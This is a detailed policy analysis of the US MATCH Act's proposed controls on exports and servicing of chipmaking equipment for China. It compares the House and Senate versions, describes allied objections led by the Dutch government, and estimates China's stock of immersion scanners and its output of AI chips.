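This test covers only part of what makes a machine a chokepoint. It leaves out whether advanced chips need the machine, how many firms sell it and whether a fab could manage with a different one. It is therefore better at identifying machines China cannot yet make well than those it would struggle to do without. Polishing tools, for example, could qualify despite Hwatsing's quick entry into that market, because officials could still find the company's volume or quality too low.

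The House bill leaves "high volume" and "comparable" undefined. The Senate bill, led by Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, defines both. Volume is sufficient if it would meet 75 per cent of current demand from all countries of concern. China has been importing about 90 immersion scanners a year, so if imports are a fair measure of demand, the threshold is about 68 machines a year. Aishengna plans to build roughly 20 in 2027.

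Under the Senate's definition, a Chinese tool would be "comparable" if officials judged that advanced chipmakers based outside the countries of concern would be at least as happy with it as with the market leader's, given its cost, throughput, reliability, precision and other relevant factors. This is a sensible standard for scanners, because it counts throughput as well as precision. But those chipmakers may avoid Chinese tools for political reasons. If officials count political risk as a relevant factor, a Chinese tool might never pass, however good it is.

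The Senate bill also has officials compare tools that "accomplish the same function". Conventional etchers cut holes in memory chips too, so officials could compare Lam's cryogenic machine with any AMEC etcher that does the same job. If they compared it only with other cryogenic machines, China would look much further behind.

Both April bills automatically cover all immersion scanners, cryogenic etchers, deposition and etch tools for through-silicon vias (TSVs), and cobalt deposition tools, without applying this test. The House bill adds that they are covered regardless of their overlay and other performance characteristics. However, neither bill defines "cryogenic", so a toolmaker could plausibly argue that the term excludes a machine like the one in Lam's experiments, where the wafer's surface was above freezing.

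### How dropping one parameter covers every immersion scanner

The replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), drops the list of four machine types. It automatically covers everything in entries 3B001 and 3B002 of the US control list, plus any equipment that meets the parameters of 3B993.f.1, "excluding the parameters described in 3B993.f.1.b.2". It uses the entries as they stood on 1 January 2026, so later changes to the control list would not affect this minimum.

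Entry 3B993.f.1 is the one that covers ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The excluded parameter is its overlay range. Without it, only the wavelength and the 45 nm resolution limit decide:

| Scanner | Minimum resolvable feature | Overlay | Covered under the present 3B993.f.1? | Covered without the overlay test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | 36 nm | 1.6 nm | Yes | Yes |
| Older immersion scanner (example) | 36 nm | 4 nm | No | Yes |
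| Best dry 193 nm scanner | 52 nm | Any | No | No |

The NXT:2000i and later models are already in 3B001, and every current immersion lens is within the 45 nm limit. So in practice, the replacement text covers the same scanners as the April bill without using the word "immersion". Neither version automatically covers dry scanners.

The most capable TSV etchers and the main cobalt tools also stay on the list, because earlier rules already put them in 3B001. The entries that best describe cryogenic etchers are in 3B993.c, which the replacement text does not mention.

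### What cryogenic etchers lost

The amended text still automatically covers any etcher that meets the limits in 3B001, although Tom's Hardware reported that the amendment dropped cryogenic etchers "entirely" while leaving the core of the bill intact. The countrywide ban also still covers immersion scanners and everything else in 3B001 and 3B002.

Officials could also add cryogenic etchers under the general test. AMEC's low-temperature machine is only a few months old, so they could reasonably find that China does not make such machines in high volume. Under the replacement text, they must also consider several components, including electrostatic chucks and radio-frequency power generators, which etchers use.

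The claim that the loss was cosmetic is more persuasive for YMTC, the most likely Chinese buyer. Besides its countrywide controls, the bill restricts sales to "key" factories of every item that US law can reach, whether or not the item is a chokepoint. Key factories include Chinese-owned ones that make advanced chips, and YMTC's NAND has far more than 128 layers, the threshold for counting as advanced. Allies would have to apply the same restriction. If Japan refused, the United States would claim authority over Tokyo Electron's sales to YMTC, which it now leaves to Japanese law.

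AMEC and other Chinese toolmakers could not buy a foreign cryogenic etcher to take apart, because the bill also treats their facilities as key factories. Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing factories in China would have been exempt even if cryogenic etchers had stayed on the list, as long as the companies kept those factories.

That leaves research institutes, makers of less advanced chips and companies buying on someone else's behalf. Few of them have a legitimate use for a machine that cuts very deep holes. A countrywide ban would change little for YMTC. It matters more for enforcement, because it would stop a sale to a front company without anyone having to prove where the machine was going.

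The House committee also shortened the list of restricted companies. The April bill named Huawei and Hua Hong and covered any factory that either had ever owned. The replacement text names neither, so Hua Hong's Fab 6 would be a key factory only if it made advanced chips. Reports that a 7 nm process is under development there would therefore be very important.

### The June amendment

In June Michael Baumgartner, the MATCH Act's House sponsor, proposed adding it to the defence bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This version compares Chinese machines with products sold by "the United States and allied supplier countries" rather than with the global market leader's product.

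The amendment doesn't specify which allied products count, so the new benchmark could be harder or easier to meet. Lam leads the market in etching memory holes, but if Tokyo Electron's new machine turns out to be better, a Chinese etcher could match Lam's and still fall short of an allied product. If matching any allied product were enough, however, a Chinese scanner as good as ASML's older NXT:1980i might qualify even though ASML sells better models. Under either reading, officials clearly would not have to compare a Chinese market leader with itself.

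The amendment also requires officials to consult allies when they draw up the list, and it lets them keep some reports to Congress confidential. Like the 22 April House text, it sets no date for judging China's abilities, whereas the first bills use the date of enactment. Officials could therefore take a machine off the list once China caught up, but only if they had added it themselves. Immersion scanners are part of the legal minimum and would stay on the list until the law expired.

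### From talks to unilateral controls

Under the two later House texts, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Immediately after enactment, US officials ask allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls.
2. Within 90 days, they identify the chokepoint machines and key factories.
3. Within 120 days, they report to Congress on the talks.
4. Within 240 days, the Commerce Department issues rules for American-made machines. Officials certify that all allied suppliers have matching controls, or they list the countries that do not.
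5. The department can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
6. If officials can't certify that every ally has matching controls, the department imposes US controls on machines from the countries on the list.

If President Trump signed the law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the extension. The original bills allow 150 days plus a 90-day extension, so their latest deadline would be 28 August.

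The department could claim authority over the foreign machines directly or restrict the use of American parts in them. For example, it could stop Cymer, ASML's American laser subsidiary, from supplying lasers for scanners bound for China. The later texts also suggest removing the exemptions that now protect most allies from US rules on foreign-made machines.

Allies could write their own rules, provided these had the same practical effect. The Netherlands and Japan already require licences for many of these scanners, so the bill would mainly change how they decide applications. The Dutch government now judges each buyer separately, but under the bill it would have to refuse nearly all sales of immersion scanners to Chinese-owned factories, including those making 28 nm chips for cars.

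The Senate bill gives an administration more room than the House versions do to avoid a confrontation with allies. Before imposing controls on an ally, officials would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially undermine national security. In the House versions, controls follow automatically unless officials certify that all allies have complied. The later House texts also bar the Commerce Department from using the extension to accept weaker allied rules or to put American companies at a technological disadvantage.

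US officials could lift the controls on an ally that adopted matching rules, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened those rules. The House versions of the bill would expire after five years, while the Senate version has no expiry date. If a House version became law at the end of 2026, it would lapse at the end of 2031, before the AI Futures Project expects China to reach large-scale 7 nm production on its own scanners. The Commerce Department could still keep similar controls under its general powers.

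| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House replacement, 22 April | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for Chinese machines | Global market leader | Global market leader | Global market leader | US and allied products |
| Chinese volume needed | "High" | 75% of demand | "High" | "High" |
| Immersion scanners | Named | Named | All, through 3B993.f.1 | All, through 3B993.f.1 |
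| Cryogenic etchers | Named | Named | If in 3B001 or added by officials | If in 3B001 or added by officials |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Decisions on sales | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Expiry | 5 years | None | 5 years | 5 years |

News reports often mix these versions. Tom's Hardware reported the removal of cryogenic etchers, which came with the replacement text, alongside the 150-day deadline and five named companies from the original bill. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) still gave the 150-day deadline in October. Hindustan Times reports that allies have eight months, which could mean the later House deadline or the Senate deadline with its full extension. A report that the bill "bans cryogenic etchers" may therefore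 not be true of every version.

### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors want to stop China from buying machines for permitted factories and then using them for advanced chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes their solution as judging companies and their affiliates, rather than only individual plants. The sponsors also want to stop foreign toolmakers from taking sales that American companies have to refuse. An investigation by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers sold $26.2 billion of equipment to Chinese state-owned companies in 2024, up from $9.5 billion in 2022. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, reports these figures and accepts that they justify tougher action, though it opposes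 the act.

Moolenaar also argues that ASML has little to gain in the long run from its Chinese sales, because Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out. Ricketts told Politico he would not change the bill to protect European companies, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*.

American toolmakers have mixed interests. The bill would stop foreign rivals from making sales that American companies can't, but it would also close off more of the Chinese market to American companies. Applied Materials depends on China for a larger share of its revenue than ASML does, Hindustan Times reports. On 16 October the industry association SEMI, the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Foreign Trade Council asked Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments to the defence bill. They warned that technical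 definitions written into law go out of date, according to Amuse on X. That is a fair criticism of the later House texts, which tie the minimum list to the control entries of January 2026. Officials could add newer machines each year but could not remove anything on that list.

The White House reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the act to equipment for advanced chips and spare older production. That would reduce the side effects, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, according to Hindustan Times. But the scanners used for older chips can also make advanced ones, so the narrower rule would again depend on checking what each factory makes.

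The Dutch government's main objection is that Washington would be deciding Dutch export policy. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). The second claim is overstated, because the bill's texts would still let ASML sell dry scanners to many Chinese factories that make older chips and supply existing foreign-owned plants. But ASML would lose most of its immersion business in China. Critics say up to $9 billion of its Chinese sales is at risk, according to the October article by IO+.

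Other European governments have taken the Dutch side. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. France's trade minister said that all the EU's instruments remained available. A senior European official told Politico that when European officials complained to the Trump administration, it replied that the bill was Congress's idea.

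Opponents in the United States argue that a fixed test would weaken Trump as a negotiator. Amuse on X imagines a deal in which the Dutch stop supporting the best scanners at several advanced Chinese factories but keep case-by-case licensing for older ones. Trump might prefer that deal because it would take effect sooner, but the act would let him accept it only if it had the same practical effect as the US controls. Supporters can reply that the Dutch have less reason to offer anything if they know Trump may never take action.

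Recent history supports both arguments. The Dutch government began to control the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i in 2024, after the United States had done so. US pressure worked without a new law, but it also resembled what the MATCH Act would require, because it relied on a US rule that covered Dutch machines and exempted governments that adopted their own controls. The act would go further, since the 2024 arrangement still let the Dutch approve individual sales.

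Japan has at least as much at stake, because the bill would affect both Nikon's scanners and Tokyo Electron's etchers. Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. Even so, the Japanese government seems to have kept any objections mostly private.

Beijing would gain from a split between the allies. After meeting in November, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint declaration reaffirming the importance of consultations on export controls. This year China also adopted decrees that can heavily penalize foreign companies for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law. Opponents also expect the act to speed up Chinese toolmaking.

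### Into the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the replacement text by 36 votes to 8 in April, according to Amuse on X. Supporters then turned to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved its own version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Ricketts's side had its own text, Senate Amendment 6585, which kept the 150-day deadline and the 90-day extension. On 12 November three House committee chairmen called for the final defence bill to include the MATCH Act and three other export-control bills, according to Zhang.

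On 3 December, the act gained the last approval it was known to need for inclusion in the final defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it, as House and Senate leaders already had. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that negotiators had made few changes. One was to require US permission for servicing restricted machines instead of banning it outright, an approach the House texts had taken since April.

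On 4 December, Sjoerdsma said that despite the concession, the Dutch government still wanted to stop the bill and would consider how to resist its application if it passed, according to tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, summarizing a Bloomberg report. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

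As of 5 December, congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Every known version of the MATCH Act covers all immersion scanners, so the final text probably will too. Coverage of cryogenic etchers is less certain, because the original Senate bill included them automatically but the House removed that provision from its version.

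## Servicing and components as a second point of control

A ban on sales would leave China with the scanners it already has. The think tank CTS estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, not counting those in foreign-owned fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. CTS therefore also wants to restrict spare parts and maintenance at advanced fabs, because a scanner needs both to stay accurate for long.

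### What wears out

The laser needs replacement parts more often than any other part of a scanner. It can fire about 6,000 pulses a second, or about 63 billion a year if it runs a third of the time. Each electrical discharge erodes the electrodes, and the fluorine in the laser gas corrodes the inside of the chamber. Laser makers rate chambers for tens of billions of pulses, so a busy scanner could wear one out within about a year. The ultraviolet light also gradually damages the windows, prisms and gratings inside the laser.

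Other parts of the scanner age over months or years. The parts that hold the water under the lens collect deposits, which can break loose and spoil wafers. Each wafer rests on thousands of tiny pins, which wear down unevenly until the wafer no longer lies flat. The projection lens ages much more slowly, but it is the hardest part to replace.

A scanner's calibration also drifts. A fab's own engineers can correct small drifts by measuring test wafers, but a major repair requires a fuller calibration that relies on ASML's software and procedures. Drift affects advanced chips first. At a 32 nm pitch, the usual errors can leave a margin of only 1 nm for cuts, so a slightly larger drift would start to damage wires, though a scanner with the same drift could still print 28 nm chips.

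ASML's *Customer Support* reports that the company keeps spare parts close to its customers and meets more than 99 per cent of requests within 24 hours. Without that stock, a failed sensor could idle a scanner for months instead of a day.

Etchers wear out faster than scanners, but many of the worn parts are simpler. Plasma erodes the ring around the wafer and the plate above it that feeds in gas. A cryogenic chamber that processes 1,137 wafers a month, at 33 minutes each, runs its plasma for about 625 hours a month. If a ring lasted 500 hours, the fab would have to replace it every 24 days. Specialist firms besides the toolmaker can machine these rings, so an etcher might not stop within 24 days if the toolmaker cut off supplies. The cold chuck, chiller and power generators last longer but are harder to copy.

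YMTC kept selling competitive memory after the 2022 US controls, which suggests that a memory maker can survive without American service engineers. But outsiders cannot tell from its products how many of its American etchers have broken down or how many Chinese etchers have replaced them.

### How soon China's scanners would degrade

*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (CNAS, 2025) gives the shortest published estimate, predicting that a service cut-off would "significantly degrade" China's immersion fleet in a year. It is a short commentary with no failure data or model. Its evidence is one unnamed expert's statement that ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months. Fedasiuk and Torres gave the same interval four months later, possibly from the same source. They concluded that the fleet could run indefinitely if servicing continued.

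In November 2026 IO+ reported that Chinese fabs would face falling yields within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It gave no source or calculation. The period equals two or three missed six-monthly visits, so the figure may be based on that schedule. FDD Action, which supports the MATCH Act, gives a longer estimate.

| Source | Predicted effect | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Significant degradation of the fleet | 1 year | One expert's six-month maintenance interval |
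| IO+ | Falling yields | 12 to 18 months | None given |
| FDD Action | Huawei's fleet obsolete | A few years | Constant need for the makers' engineers, plus tighter limits on new sales |

These predictions concern different outcomes, so they could all be right. A scanner might lose accuracy in the first year and still print coarse layers in the fifth. But a maintenance interval is a poor guide to when a machine will fail, just as a car that misses two services usually keeps running. Because lasers wear, a fab with no spare laser chambers could plausibly have trouble within a year. A fab that has stockpiled chambers could last much longer, but nobody has published figures on Chinese stocks.

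Even severe degradation of the scanners might not stop production of Huawei's AI chips. If nine in ten of the 343 scanners failed, about 34 would remain, and under the most pessimistic estimate above, making Huawei's 2026 logic dies would take nine. The remaining scanners would be enough only if they were accurate enough for 7 nm work and the government gave AI processors priority over memory and other chips.

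### From a ban to a licence

In April 2024, the U.S. government was already pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing some machines in China, according to Lim (2024), *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said the company could still service the affected machines, but not with spare parts under U.S. export control. He expected this to affect only a limited number of Chinese plants, according to Asia Financial's *ASML Will Not Service Some China Equipment, Outgoing CEO Hints*.

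According to Bits&Chips, later reports suggested the Dutch government would go further and let ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China lapse at the end of 2024. But ASML was still servicing Chinese customers in April 2026, which CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) criticised.

The MATCH Act defines servicing broadly. The replacement text from the U.S. House of Representatives includes installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training, process adjustments and passing on "industry best practices for maintenance", whether in person or remotely. Under this definition, an engineer in the Netherlands who talked a Chinese technician through a repair by phone would be servicing the machine.

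The original House bill would have banned servicing. The later House texts keep a presumption of denial for new machines but require only a licence for servicing. The requirement covers chokepoint machines anywhere in China, except in existing foreign-owned factories. At key factories, it covers every item that US law can reach. ASML would therefore need a licence to repair an immersion scanner in a Chinese-owned 28 nm fab. Tokyo Electron would need one to repair an etcher at YMTC, even if officials never listed that etcher as a chokepoint.

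The replacement text is softer than a ban, but how much softer depends on an ambiguous clause. The clause requires officials to certify that the United States and its allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean only that the allies must be as strict as the United States, in which case officials could allow maintenance at fabs making car chips and refuse it at SMIC's 7 nm lines. But the preceding clause requires a presumption of denial for exports, so "the same standard" could also mean refusing most servicing.

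The bill also suggests enforcing the rule through General Prohibition 10, an existing US regulation that forbids people to service an item they know was exported illegally. CNAS argues in a 2025 commentary that this regulation already gives the US government a legal basis to restrict servicing, because advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired some equipment in violation of US rules. The argument is weaker for scanners that ASML sold legally, so a new licence requirement would matter for those.

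A complete ban would also deprive the allies of information. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that ASML told US officials it can detect any loss of connection across its EUV fleet and that customers can't move those machines without its help. ASML did not make these claims about immersion scanners, but its engineers can see when they visit whether a scanner is still where they installed it.

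### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers also buy foreign parts for their own machines. Under the replacement text, officials would have to consider whether chokepoints include electrostatic chucks, deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers, radio-frequency power generators and impedance matching networks, which are circuits that keep the generator's power flowing into an etcher's plasma instead of reflecting back. Because Chinese toolmakers' sites count as key factories, the bill would also stop Aishengna and AMEC from buying any other foreign part that can be controlled under US law.

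Controls on parts could stay effective longer than a ban on complete machines. A ban on scanners stops working once China can make enough good ones, and a shortage of parts would delay that. Aishengna's scanner still needs some imported parts, according to Capacity's *China's DUV machines threaten ASML's chip monopoly*. If the laser is one of them, losing access to it would force the company to find a Chinese replacement, adjust the scanner to it and repeat the fab trials.

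The delay would end sooner for some parts than for others. UBS has noticed a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and laser subsystems, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Patents show what Chinese engineers are working on, but not whether their lasers can run for billions of pulses without failing.

Parts are much harder to police than scanners because they are small and many have other uses. Makers of solar panels and display screens also use radio-frequency generators. Eye surgeons use 193 nm lasers, though theirs don't have the narrow band of wavelengths a scanner needs. Officials would have to write limits that separate these products from those toolmakers want. SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2023 that the first lithography restrictions left large gaps in the supply of components and chemicals.

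A dispute in December 2025 showed how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a sale of parts. Dutch broadcasters reported that ASML had supplied components to a Chinese military research institute. ASML replied that the list reporters had shown it contained "older, generic parts" that needed no licence, according to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*. The Dutch foreign ministry confirmed that not every part of a lithography machine needs authorization, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*. In *ASML deserved better*, van der Lugt (2025) objected that the broadcasters never said what the parts were or which machines they fitted.

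Several advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's, have upgraded ASML scanners with stages, optics and sensors bought through secondary channels, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Independent engineers installed the parts because ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance on these machines but not substantial upgrades. Fedasiuk and Torres want to restrict complete machines first and vital components through later legislation.

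### Stripping machines and hiring engineers

Opponents of a service ban argue that it would help ASML's Chinese rivals. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran, told Hindustan Times that ASML's machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and mine their data. Schilling makes the same argument to German readers in *Lithografie im Chipkrieg*.

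Stripping scanners for spare parts would help with some repairs more than others. If Chinese fabs scrapped a quarter of their 343 scanners, they would have 86 machines' worth of parts for the other 257. That would be a good supply of sensors and circuit boards, which fail more or less at random. It would be less useful for laser chambers and other parts that wear out steadily, because those parts would be worn in the scrapped machines too.

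The staff and data may be worth more than the parts. ASML's local engineers know which faults are common and how to fix them, and a ban would leave many of them without work. Aishengna could learn from the records of hundreds of scanners how parts age and how the machines correct themselves, instead of running its own scanners for years to find out.

CNAS argues that China has few high-end lithography engineers and would have to choose between repairing old machines and developing new ones. This is probably true at first. But engineers who learn to rebuild ASML scanners gain knowledge they can use in Chinese ones, so the trade-off should shrink over time.

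Chinese firms can already take apart machines they own, though it may not be easy. In October 2025, TrendForce relayed a claim in The National Interest that Chinese engineers had damaged an ASML scanner while trying to reverse-engineer it and had to ask ASML for help. The claim relies on unnamed sources, but if it is true, a service ban would have left them with a broken scanner and less reason to stay on good terms with ASML.

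### What a ban would cost ASML

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be a loss of €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion. But IO+ reported in October 2026 that the usual estimate of the service revenue at stake is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure probably includes lost sales of new machines, since few chipmakers would buy a scanner that nobody could install or repair.

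An industry analyst cited by Reuters expected a smaller loss, putting the effect of the new US rules on ASML's sales at a "single digit" percentage, according to Global Times' *ASML chief warns tighter China restrictions would speed rival tools*. The difference may depend on whether other customers would buy the scanners that China could not. Demand is strong enough that some customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Even if ASML sold the scanners elsewhere, it could not replace the income from maintaining machines already in China.

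Dassen told reporters in October 2026 that limits on immersion technology "might slow down China" but would not stop it from building its own machines. ASML has an obvious interest in that argument. But in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (July 2026), Liu reported that some independent analysts also worried more about Washington than about Chinese competitors, and thought ASML's dominance was safe unless the United States intervened.

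## What the controls have done so far to Chinese chip production

China spent $38 billion on equipment and services from the five leading foreign toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, the year the United States introduced its broad controls. Chinese fabs still make few AI chips, and at low yields, so the controls have had some effect. But many of the machines China bought are models that the MATCH Act would ban.

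### The buying surge

The spending figures come from an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies US competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Over 11 months, its staff collected information from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, which all cooperated and together hold an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world market. The data cover the companies' 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025, and the committee assumed that the companies' numbers were accurate. Moolenaar chairs the committee and supports the MATCH Act, so the report's recommendations are those of an advocate. The sales figures are still probably the best available outside the industry.

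China's purchases of immersion scanners grew especially fast. It took 26 per cent of those ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. Its orders for the NXT:1980i, the best model Chinese fabs could still get, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its orders for the better NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero because the Dutch government had restricted them.

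China's share of ASML's revenue is lower than its share of machines because ASML's most expensive scanners, the EUV models, are sold elsewhere. The table shows China's share of revenue from new and refurbished machines. The figures come from several reports on ASML's results, including ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025), an article in The Edge Singapore, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

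| Period | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | Hindustan Times |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% | TechPowerUp |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 47% | ICT Business |
| All of 2024 | 41% | Lianhe Zaobao |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 27% | The Edge Singapore |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% | The Edge Singapore |
| All of 2025 | 33% | Lianhe Zaobao |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | Lianhe Zaobao |
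| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | Lianhe Zaobao |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% | Tom's Hardware |

China is still buying from ASML in 2026, though its share of the company's sales is lower. Including servicing, China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, or about €9.5 billion. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its total sales in 2026, The Vanguard USA reports, which would be about €8.9 billion. On those figures, the share falls mainly because sales to other countries grow. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026) applies the 20 per cent to machines alone, in which case Chinese spending falls further. Either way, China was still taking 60 to 70 per cent of ASML's immersion scanners in early 2026.

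### How many scanners China has

In the most detailed count, CTS estimates that Chinese-owned fabs had imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML by early 2026. According to Lianhe Zaobao, about 270 of these are NXT:1980i machines, 28 are the more accurate NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, and about 45 are older. CTS did not subtract scanners that fabs had retired or re-exported, so the number still working is probably somewhat lower.

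Other published figures look like the same estimate rounded differently. IO+ gives "more than 300" and Hindustan Times "at least 340", more than double the number at the end of 2023. That fits the CTS figures, which include about 90 scanners imported in 2024 and 89 in 2025. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about 180 imports between 2021 and 2024 is also compatible. But these estimates may not be independent. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and 70 per cent of that is 90, so anyone starting from ASML's figures would get the same answer.

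Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin* gives a much larger number, reporting that the MATCH Act would affect about 1,400 ASML DUV systems in China. The number seems to come from an interview with Shen Bo, ASML's head in China, reported in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*. Shen's count combined lithography and metrology machines, so it includes dry scanners and measuring tools. It probably also includes machines in foreign-owned fabs. The 600 in that headline was a mistranslation, as Tom's Hardware later acknowledged.

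### What the fabs produce

Unnamed industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times put the yield on China's advanced chips at about 40 per cent, against the usual 80, but did not specify the size of the chip. A 40 per cent yield is plausible for a large chip. At the defect density SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC's 7 nm process, 0.14 per square centimetre, a die of 6.5 square centimetres would have a yield of 40 per cent. At half that density, roughly TSMC's level, the same die would have a yield of 63 per cent. The 80 per cent may therefore refer to smaller chips, in which case the comparison makes SMIC look worse than it is.

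SMIC does worse with finer processes. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that its 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20 per cent. Despite the higher cost, TechInsights found that SMIC's newest process is less dense than a true 5 nm process.

Estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei produced in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists three:

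| Estimate for 2025 | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US government | No more than 200,000 | Chips that Huawei makes domestically |
| Press reports | 250,000 | Production, expressed as Ascend 910Cs |
| Outside analysis | 800,000 | Production that draws on stockpiled parts |

Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies accounts for most of the gap. Fedasiuk and Torres also put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 800,000, but explain that most of those chips used wafers TSMC had made before sanctions stopped the trade. Huawei got at least two million dies from TSMC, which would be enough for about 750,000 Ascend 910Cs after packaging losses. The estimate of 200,000 to 250,000 is therefore the better guide to what Chinese fabs can make.

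By comparison, the committee expected US companies to deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Huawei's domestic output would be less than 2 per cent of that, and many of the American chips are two to four times as powerful as an Ascend 910C. Fedasiuk and Torres similarly put China's capacity at 1 to 2 per cent of the US-led industry's.

The outside analysis expected production to fall to around 300,000 chips in 2026 if China could not get more HBM, so its forecast depends on a shortage of memory rather than scanners. Huawei's own target of 1.6 million logic dies would be enough for about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs.

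Huawei may soon have a second source of logic dies. It planned to move some AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax. Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was aiming for a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 3,000 wafers a month and the 33 per cent yield estimated for SMIC's largest dies, Huali would produce about 770,000 good dies a year, almost half of Huawei's target. Output is likely to be lower at first, because new processes usually start with lower yields and the US government halted some equipment shipments to Huali in April.

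Chinese memory makers have grown much faster. According to Tom's Hardware, CXMT processed about 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 and should reach about 350,000 by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware describes lithography as the limit on further growth. Most of that output is ordinary DRAM, but CXMT also plans to make HBM in volume. CTS believes the NXT:1980i scanner is good enough to make HBM2 and HBM2e, two older generations. The same scanners could therefore relieve the memory shortage that holds back Huawei.

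CXMT has had easier access to foreign machines than its rivals. The committee noted that CXMT was the main Chinese producer of advanced chips not on the Entity List. Its sister company, Changxin Jidian, was under no US restrictions and bought from all five toolmakers. YMTC has been on the list since December 2022. It was still among each toolmaker's 30 largest Chinese customers for 2022 to 2024 combined, though some of those sales came before the listing.

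### Whether the controls slowed advanced production

The best evidence that the controls have held back Chinese chip production comes from EUV. IO+ reports that in 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV scanner to China at the last minute. A Chinese chipmaker had therefore been ready to buy one, and by now it would have had years to learn to use it. Instead, SMIC has to rely on multiple patterning, which lowers yield and takes more scanner time.

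The committee also found that China's capacity for advanced logic had expanded little since the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, while its share of older chips kept rising. China subsidizes both, so the difference suggests that the controls mattered, but doesn't prove it, because older chips are also easier to make. If SMIC can now process 60,000 advanced wafers a month, as Tom's Hardware expected, the expansion is no longer small and the committee's finding is out of date.

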